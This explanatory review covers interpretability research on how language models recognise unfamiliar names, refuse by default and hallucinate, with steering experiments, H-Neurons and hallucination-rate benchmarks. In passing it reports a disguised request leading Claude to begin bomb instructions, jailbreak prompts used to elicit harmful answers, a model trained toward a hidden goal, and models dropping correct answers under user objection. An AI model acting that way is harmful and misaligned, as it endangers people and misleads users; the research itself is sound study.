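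Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of name. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

In answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, the effect depended on the strength of the steering. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200, roughly the length of the residual stream vector, it answered that it lacked access to personal details. At 400, the low end of the strengths used in the main test, it answered that it couldn't find any information about such a player, but at 500 it began to describe a professional soccer player. From 700 the output was often garbled. The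 latent therefore produces a sensible refusal only within a limited range of strengths.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, deleting the unknown direction from the model's weights. Each matrix that writes to the residual stream can be adjusted so that its output never has a component along a chosen direction, d. For any output vector v, the adjusted matrix produces

v − (v · d) d

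where d has length 1. After they did this to every such matrix, no part of the model could write along the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model ordinarily uses it.

The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity latent increased refusals and deleting its direction reduced them, but adding the known-entity latent did not.

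### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The latents also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 carry attributes from the name to the final position for all four types of name. For the name "Kawhi Leonard", the layer 18 head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of the player's teams, and the layer 20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

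A head attends more to a position when the dot product between the final position's query and that position's key is larger. Each key is computed from the residual stream at its own position, so adding a direction at the name changes the key there and can change how much the head attends to the name, even though the query stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads attended less to a known name when the unknown-entity latent was added at its last token, and more to an unknown name when the known-entity latent was added.

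They compared each latent's average effect on attention across the later heads with that of ten random latents, one at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity latent had a significantly larger effect than seven, and the unknown-entity latent had a significantly larger effect than all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent again exceeded all ten. The top unknown-entity latent exceeded only one, although the second-ranked unknown-entity latent exceeded nine.

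For Gemma, these tests used a steering strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength used to produce refusals. Based on measurements in Che and Li (2026), *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, this should raise the activation of the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B by about 28, to near the highest value they saw on real questions (about 32). The attention tests were therefore closer to normal operation than the refusal tests.

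Reduced attention could be one way an unfamiliar name leads to a made-up answer. If the heads carry less information from the name, the rest of the sentence has more influence, so the model might answer with a likely sport that has nothing to do with the person. That last step is a guess, since these experiments measured attention and not which wrong answers the model gave.

### Asking the model directly

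Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The difference was positive even for unknown names, so the model favoured "Yes" when the correct answer was "No". Adding the unknown-entity latent to known names reduced the difference, and adding the known-entity latent to unknown names increased it a little. The signal can therefore influence the model's answers about its own knowledge, but it is evidently too weak to make the model favour "No" for unknown names.

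A detector of familiar names also can't show whether the model knows a particular fact. The model might know a film's director but not its running time. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for latents that predict errors, using only the questions that a chat model had attempted. They read the residual stream at a marker token between the question and the answer, and scored each latent by how much its average activation differed between right and wrong answers, relative to the activation's variability. As before, they ranked latents by their worst score across types.

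This produced the latent for undisclosed or uncertain matters in Gemma 2B IT, which had an AUROC of 0.73. That figure covers only films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost every question about players. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B had similar latents. Some of their predictive power might come from whether the model knows the name, since a model presumably makes more errors about names it doesn't know.

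### Why a base-model direction works in a chat model

Gemma Scope's autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, which had no special training to decline questions, yet the same directions control refusals in the chat model. This is probably because chat training starts from the base model's weights. The base model already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, perhaps because this helps it predict text. When Google added examples that encourage refusals, training could connect this existing signal to refusing without building a new detector. Ferrando and colleagues see their result as support for the broader hypothesis that fine-tuning often repurposes existing mechanisms.

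Kazei (2026) found in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that a base-model latent also works in the chat version of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B. The latent promotes the word "As", which usually begins the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). Kazei added it just before the first word of each response to 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The most probable first word became a typical refusal opening in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the responses became actual refusals.

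Kazei's latent concerns how a refusal starts, so its transfer doesn't show that Qwen's chat training connected refusals to unfamiliar names. This model seems to respond to a different cue. The 147 questions it declined, out of 784, were all about events after its training data ends, and nearly all questions about such events mention a year. It attempted all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got about two thirds wrong.

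Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, offer a different kind of evidence that the relevant structure predates chat training. They built one direction from words that open cautious answers and another from words that open refusals. The cosine between the two was 0.1197 in one version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.1200 in the other, and they conclude that pretraining fixes this geometry. But they took both directions from the unembedding matrix, so the match might only mean that chat training hardly changed that matrix. Measuring how strongly the unknown-entity latent promotes refusal at several points during chat training would more directly test whether the structure was already there.

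### What the latents do at ordinary strength

Che and Li repeated the main experiments on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then tested the same two latents at values that occur on real questions. The original findings largely held up. On 800 held-out names, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity latent, at the low end of the original strengths, raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%, as judged by another language model. Counting responses that contained a phrase from the original list of stock refusals would have given 92% instead of 79%, presumably because some responses contained a refusal phrase but also gave an answer.

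They then asked 400 new questions about unknown names and changed the latent only at the last token of each name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to 118, the value the original steering produces, raised the share by 12 points.

Even the larger change is much smaller than the 46 points from the original steering. The question samples differed, and the original method also steered every token between the name and the response. Much of its effect probably came from those later tokens, just before the model produces its first word. Steering them strongly could make refusal more likely without making the name seem less familiar.

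For a more direct test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known names with 148 similar questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer the questions about unknown names 28 percentage points more often. They copied a latent's value from the unknown name to the known one and measured how much of this gap the change produced, then copied in the other direction and measured how much of the gap it removed. They did the same with a dense direction, the difference between the average residual streams for the two groups, which doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder. For Llama 3.1 8B, they tested only a dense direction, on 400 pairs with a gap of 45 points.

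| Signal copied at the last token of the name | Share of the gap that appears in known names | Share of the gap that disappears in unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

No single latent had an effect clearly different from zero. The dense directions had larger effects, so the model's behaviour depends on some information about familiarity at the name, but most of that information lies outside these two latents. In Llama, copying the dense direction into known names was nearly enough to reproduce the refusals, but removing it from unknown names had little effect. Other parts of the network might carry the same information and compensate for its removal.

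These small effects seem to conflict with the sharp fall in refusals when Ferrando and colleagues deleted the unknown direction from the weights. The difference may come from how widely each edit was applied. Che and Li also studied a direction for refusing in general. Setting it to zero at one token and layer cut refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every token and layer cut them by 45. A test at one token can therefore miss most of a direction's influence. But deleting a direction everywhere also removes anything else the model writes along it, including signals near the response that are unrelated to names. Deleting the unknown direction at every layer, but only at the name's tokens, would help decide between these explanations.

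### Results in other models and languages

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search in a much larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. A linear probe reached 0.89, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in that sample. The sparse autoencoder therefore gave the signal a readable label but did not clearly improve detection. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder's *Where Confabulation Lives* used a different dataset and also found directions that change how a model responds when it would otherwise make up facts about unknown names.

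A latent or direction that detects unfamiliar names doesn't necessarily control how the model responds to them. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues found a latent in layer 22 that fired on 88% of their invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused, possibly because layer 22 comes after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that carry attributes from the name. They also found a dense direction that separated the real names from the invented ones perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more.

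An informal experiment tested the Gemma 2 2B base model in English and Arabic. The English test compared "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with the same sentence about an invented Michael Batkin. For Batkin, the model gave "basketball" a probability of 3.4%. About 4,700 features were active only on the Jordan sentence. Adding them to the Batkin sentence at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" to 12.5%, which made it the top answer, but at five times their strength the output became incoherent. In Arabic, the equivalent procedure raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 19% to 28% at normal strength but cut it to 5% at double strength.

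The experiment can't establish that Arabic circuits are generally more fragile, because it used only a handful of names and an Arabic circuit for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength. The features active only for Jordan also include information about Jordan, so adding them might have transferred basketball rather than a separate familiarity signal. Removing them from the Jordan sentence did about as much damage as removing the same number of random features. The Arabic measure is also ambiguous, because the word for "ball" begins the names of several sports.

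### Fame and knowledge

The labels in all the Wikidata-based tests are rough. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some attributes, such as a common film genre, without knowing the name. It can also know a good deal about a name but fail on the few attributes they asked about. These errors put some names in the wrong group, which probably makes the latents look somewhat worse than they are.

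A more serious problem is that the names a model can recall facts about tend to be famous. A latent that responded only to how often a name occurred in the training text would also fire on most known names and few unknown ones. Dropping names for which the model gave only one right answer makes the two groups easier to separate, but it may also remove many of the cases in which a name's fame doesn't match what the model knows about it. To tell whether a latent tracks fame or knowledge, researchers need famous names about which the model gets the facts wrong.

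Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented names. A linear probe on the residual stream at the end of the question separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in every model (an AUROC of at least 0.99). It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so it wasn't merely detecting odd spellings. Yet the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19.

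Under the strict grading, a model failed if it named the right sport but invented a title that the athlete never won. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33. Under both standards, accuracy rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model. Probes were also much less reliable at distinguishing which famous athletes the model described correctly, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.93 depending on the model and the standard. Brzezinka didn't test the latents in Gemma, but the result shows that a model can have a strong signal for familiar names and still get many of the facts wrong.

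An entity's fame also helps a model recall some facts more than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on hundreds of facts about universities, bridges, sports clubs and similar entities. Models were much better at recognising the names of more prominent entities, but only slightly better at giving their founding years. A plausible explanation is that a model has to see the fact itself often enough, not just the name. Between 37% and 47% of responses to questions about years were wrong, compared with less than 1% for capitals. A detector of familiar names would give little warning of such errors.

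Che and Li tested the link between recognition and recall by asking about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was right 11 percentage points more often with the common name, which also activated the known-entity latent more strongly. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. In these cases, therefore, the latent's stronger activation accompanies better recall but does not cause it.

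A clear familiarity signal also doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer. The four models in Brzezinka's study gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and refused only twice.

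## How does a known name switch off "I can't answer", and when does that cause hallucination?

A model needs some further mechanism to turn unfamiliarity into a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues give the most detailed account of one, which they traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their evidence suggests that the chat model declines to answer by default and that a familiar name turns this default off. The model may then make something up if the name is familiar but the answer isn't.

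### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues first gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, so that it behaved like a base model. It continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. This prediction is sensible because the name of a sport almost always comes next in ordinary text, and the model had no information about which one.

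The researchers asked Claude in a chat which sport Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word. This time it apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. To find out why, they built an attribution graph for "I", the first token of the apology. Claude's refusals very often begin with this token, so its causes are a good proxy for the causes of the refusal.

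An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are mostly features active on the prompt, and its arrows show how much each feature raises or lowers others further along. The features come from the same replacement model as in the Dallas and "rabbit" examples. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes that model in detail.

The graph for Batkin contains two competing paths. On one, features related to sport activate features that promote the names of sports, which alone would produce an answer like "Pickleball". The other path promotes the apology and outweighs the first. It centres on a group of "can't answer" features. In other text, these are active when the assistant questions the premise of a user's question or says it has too little information to respond.

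The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that fire on chat-formatted prompts in general. Because this input doesn't depend on Michael Batkin's name, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that "can't answer" is on by default in every chat. A group of "unknown name" features activates "can't answer" further. These features get their input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. Any name would supply similar input, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

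This circuit treats a name as unknown unless something marks it as known. This may be easier to learn than the reverse, because a model can't store a separate detector for each of the unlimited number of names it has never seen. It can, however, connect the features for people it knows to a shared mechanism that switches off "I can't answer".

The claim that the "can't answer" features are on by default in every chat is based on the connections in a few graphs. In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues tested a different feature more directly, in a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They presented 100 short questions and statements, each with and without chat formatting. The feature was active on all 100 with the formatting and on one without it. Training can therefore tie a feature to the chat format itself. Running the same test on the "can't answer" features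 would be a simple way to check whether they are on by default.

### What a familiar name changes

If the model declines by default, something must override that default when it answers ordinary questions. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that features for familiar names and topics turn off the "can't answer" features. They tested this by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". All the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than for Batkin. In the graph, features related to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

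They then directly activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, and the model stopped apologising and named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the correct answer.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse. One possible reason is that the "known answer" features inhibit both "unknown name" and "can't answer".

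An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose chat formatting adds 4 to "can't answer". A name gives "unknown name" a starting activation of 3, and whatever remains of that activation is added to "can't answer". Each unit of "known answer" subtracts 1 from both, neither can fall below zero, and the model declines if "can't answer" ends up above 3. For Batkin, "known answer" is 0, so "can't answer" is 4 + 3 = 7 and the model declines. For Jordan, suppose "known answer" is 8. "Unknown name" and "can't answer" both fall to zero, and the model answers. If researchers then force "unknown name" back up to 3, the total for "can't answer" is 4 + 3 − 8, which is below zero, so the model still answers.

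This might explain the failed intervention, but the graph could also be incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results for Gemma 2 2B also suggest this, since single latents had little effect on refusals at ordinary values.

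Attribution graphs also do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, or why a feature that might have activated did not. In Gemma, the familiarity latents change how much later heads attend to a name. If something similar happens in Claude, an attribution graph would not show it.

### The Karpathy and Batson prompts

The circuit should fail when a name is familiar enough to switch off "can't answer" but the model doesn't know the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues examined one such failure. They asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The guess is plausible because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field. But this doesn't explain why the model guessed instead of saying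 it couldn't answer.

For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Its graph resembled the one for Batkin, with "can't answer" features receiving input from chat-format features and two "unknown name" features. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers activated them, activity in the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features fell and the model invented a paper. Stronger activation had a stronger effect.

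On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially inhibited the "known" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

In the invented example, a "known answer" activation of 3 would be enough to cause the error, because it would reduce "unknown name" to 0 and "can't answer" to 1, well below the threshold for declining. Cutting "known answer" to 1 would raise "unknown name" to 2 and "can't answer" to 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, so the model would decline again. A fairly weak sign of recognition can be enough in such a circuit because it reduces "can't answer" both directly and through "unknown name".

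The intervention supports the idea that recognising the name kept the model from declining. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked the answer. Karpathy has written many papers, and Claude might have named a real one on another attempt. If so, it knew more than the name and failed to recall the answer. Asking the question many times, or asking whether Karpathy wrote particular papers, would help to separate these explanations.

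The graphs for these prompts cover only how a response begins, so they don't show whether the model could correct itself later. In another case in the study, a disguised request led Claude to start giving instructions for making a bomb. Claude refused only when it began a new sentence, and it tended to refuse later when the researchers told it not to use punctuation. A made-up citation might persist for a similar reason, because the sentence has to end with some title. Nobody appears to have tested this for the Karpathy prompt.

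More importantly, this is one error on one prompt in a model from 2024. It shows one way a hallucination can happen, but not how often it happens that way.

### Tests on more names and newer models

No published study seems to trace the same failure across many prompts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku or a newer model. Such a study would collect many wrong answers about familiar names and lower the "known answer" signal in each case to its usual level for unfamiliar names. If the account is right, the model should then decline most of these questions. As a control, the study would make the same change for correct answers about equally familiar names, to measure how much knowledge it suppresses along with the errors.

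The closest thing to it is an experiment on Google's Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked the model in Polish who various athletes were. The model declined to answer for 24% of 42 well-known athletes, 81% of 42 obscure ones and 64% of 42 invented ones. Brzezinka then averaged the residual stream at layer 30 for the well-known names, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and used the difference as a familiarity direction.

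Adding this direction reduced refusals for the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Subtracting it at three times the strength raised refusals for the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. The vectors were about 13% and 39% as long as the residual stream, much shorter than those Ferrando and colleagues used to produce refusals. But Brzezinka added them at every token, including those of the response.

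As a control, random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal, but at the relevant strengths they turned all the output into nonsense. This shows that not every large perturbation makes the model refuse. It doesn't show that familiarity is the only direction with this effect, because a model producing nonsense can't refuse in a recognisable way.

Gemma 4's ordinary behaviour only partly fits the idea of a familiarity switch. Among well-known athletes, it declined mostly for those whose names produced a weaker familiarity signal (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal's strength hardly predicted which questions it would decline, though activations in later layers did. Subtracting a separate direction at layer 44 cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes by about half, but adding it had no effect on refusals for well-known ones. The model may therefore compute familiarity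 in its middle layers, then use it along with other information in later layers to determine whether to decline.

The subject of the question seems to be part of that information. In a larger test with 320 names, Gemma declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal.

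Gemma also made many errors when it didn't refuse. It answered questions about 149 of the names, but a strict automated judge marked most of its answers correct for only 13 of those names. A familiarity signal that wrongly switched off refusal could explain such errors, but Brzezinka didn't test whether this had happened. Brzezinka also notes that the steering results don't show that the model's own signal drives its refusals.

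Many models may lack this default. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the same test gave 1,600 answers each and never declined, although probes could read from their activations whether a name was real. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split across a panel of models. Some often said they didn't know a person, particularly a little-known one, while others always produced a confident biography. If a model has no tendency to decline, a familiar name has nothing to switch off. The model invents answers simply because it continues the text with something plausible, as Claude did without chat formatting.

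A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, also reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a clear internal representation of whether a question can be answered, but that this representation is distinct from the model's tendency to abstain.

Developers can try to add the missing tendency to refuse through training, but this may work least well for errors like the one about Karpathy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination by the model's internal states. The states are similar across questions in the first kind but specific to the subject in the second, because there the model is drawing on things it has learned about that subject. A Llama model trained on 1,000 examples of the first kind paired with refusals, along with 1,000 correct answers it should keep giving, refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28%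 of the subject-specific kind. The best figure reported for the subject-specific kind was 33%.

The Karpathy answer looks like the subject-specific kind, since the model correctly associated Karpathy with deep learning and then picked a paper from that field. Real knowledge about a person can therefore contribute to hallucination in two ways. It makes the name familiar, which weakens the default refusal. It may also make the internal state behind a wrong answer resemble the one behind a correct answer, so the model has no consistent pattern for learning when to refuse.

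### Neurons that predict made-up answers

The explanation based on the circuit in Claude is that hallucination depends on what the model recognises. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose instead that hallucination is one result of a general tendency to go along with whatever the user asks. They looked for individual MLP neurons whose activity predicts a false answer, and called them H-Neurons.

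They sampled ten responses to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without ever declining to answer. This excluded questions the model only sometimes got right, a precaution missing from the Karpathy example, which used a single answer. They used another model, GPT-4o, to mark the words in each response that gave the answer, such as a name or a date.

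For each neuron, they measured its share of the MLP's output at a token:

contribution = |vector added by the neuron| / |total output of the MLP|

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 and the whole MLP output has length 10, the neuron's contribution is 0.02. The researchers averaged this contribution over the answer tokens and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from those of correct responses and from all other tokens. They used both comparisons so that the classifier wouldn't select neurons that respond to factual claims or sentence structure in general.

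The training included an L1 penalty on the total size of the classifier's weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights after training are the H-Neurons. They made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in all six models, and only about one in 100,000 in some.

The table shows how often the classifiers correctly labelled individual new responses as true or false. The figures in brackets are for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, for example, who makes an invented medicine. Half the responses in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would give 50%.

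| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
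| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

On the three sets of real questions, classifiers using H-Neurons beat those using random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model. The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so their success on biomedical questions suggests that they detect something more general than the topic. They still mislabel about a quarter to a third of the answers outside TriviaQA.

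The results for invented things are more erratic. Classifiers using H-Neurons did well for five models, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than both random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as robust across all these settings, but that isn't true for this model. The high scores are also hard to interpret. No true answer exists for an invented medicine, so the "faithful" responses were presumably refusals. A classifier might do well by distinguishing refusals from attempted answers, which is easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones. This could be why even random neurons in Mistral 7B reached 80.9%.

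### Compliance as a cause

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models worked on four kinds of task. The first used questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers. The second used questions about a passage containing false information. In the third, the researchers told a model that its correct answer didn't seem right and checked whether it changed to a wrong one. The fourth paired 390 harmful requests with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

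In general, as the factor rose, the models accepted more false premises, followed more misleading passages, abandoned more correct answers and gave more harmful responses. The effect was somewhat steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, and it was not always steady. Gemma 3 4B gave in to objections more often at first, but less often as the factor rose further. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, the tendency leads a model to make up an answer when a user asks something it doesn't know.

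The four tasks don't all measure the same fault. A model that answers from a passage it has just received may be doing what the user wants, even if the passage is false. Multiplying activations by up to 3 can also take a model outside its normal range, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the uneven results. A slightly damaged model might accept a false premise because it no longer notices the error, even if it is no more inclined to comply than before.

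H-Neurons seem to acquire this role during pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models still predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and chat training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This fits with the Claude study, in which the guessing came from pretraining and the refusals from later training. The two accounts may describe opposing parts of the same mechanism. H-Neurons could make the model more likely to answer, while "can't answer" features make it less likely to, and a familiar name weakens those features.

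The accounts make different predictions. If recognition is the main cause, hallucinations should occur mostly with familiar names about which the model has learned little. If general compliance is the main cause, a model that invents facts should also tend to accept false premises and change its answers when users object, whether or not it recognises the name. One test would be to suppress H-Neurons on questions like the one about Karpathy and check whether this changes the "known answer" signal or only the model's response to it.

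### A second look at the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They labelled whole responses instead of marking the answer words first, and kept only questions that a model always got right or always got wrong across ten attempts. They counted refusals as wrong answers.

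The neurons again predicted errors. In Gemma, classifiers using only four to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and the figures for MedGemma were slightly lower. Cavus and colleagues write that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare an AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is not an equivalent measure. The results do support the claim that a handful of neurons carries information about correctness, though the signal is much weaker on NQ-Open.

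Changing the H-Neurons had little effect. When Cavus and colleagues set them to zero, Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. This is less clear for Gemma, because setting random neurons to zero also lowered its accuracy, to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The significance test compared setting H-Neurons to zero with leaving the model unchanged, not with setting random neurons to zero.

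The lower accuracy is also hard to interpret because refusals counted as errors. If the neurons encourage guessing, suppressing them might make the model decline questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly, but it might also make the answers themselves worse if the neurons help with recall. Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the tests of false premises, misleading passages, objections and harmful requests, so the evidence for general compliance still comes from the original study.

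The clearest result is that the selected neurons aren't unique. When two neurons are active on nearly the same responses, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and small changes in the data can decide which. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top neurons.

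The neurons selected also depended on the question set. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, far more than expected by chance, but BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Still, a classifier trained on one set always did better than chance on the others, and the one trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ. Information about errors therefore seems to be spread over many correlated neurons, with each search selecting only a few of them. Suppressing those few would leave the rest active, which may be why the effects were so small.

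### How often current models guess

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, but outside testers can measure how often such models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers and lets a model abstain. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a hallucination rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%.

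Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

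A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot or can tell what it knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that got 10 of 100 questions right, abstained on 89 and got one wrong would have a rate of about 1%. It could do this with a strong default refusal and only a crude signal for the few things it knows.

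The rate can also change sharply between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. This means the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it failed to answer correctly, fell from nearly all to about half. OpenAI might have lowered the rate by strengthening a default refusal, by making the model's recognition of what it knows more precise, or by training it to check an answer before giving it. Outside researchers can't tell these explanations apart because they don't have access to the model's activations.

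## Where does a stated confidence score come from?

People who can't see a model's activations can still ask it how sure it is. The number it gives might reflect an assessment of its answer, or it might only be the kind of number that usually follows such a question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced the source of the score in Gemma 3 27B and found that much of the information behind it is already present in the model by the end of the answer, before the request for a rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two much smaller models and found a group of components, mostly in the later layers, that raise the score largely regardless of whether the answer is right.

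### On request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues first had Gemma answer trivia questions. They then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" (at most 10%) to "Almost certain" (at least 90%). The ratings were fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

The two positions that matter most in this prompt are the newline just after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. We'll call the colon the rating position. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two.

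Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence at the rating position by looking back at the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result nearby and copies it to the rating position later. The vector at the newline after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt. If that vector contains a signal that controls the rating, the model must have computed the signal in advance.

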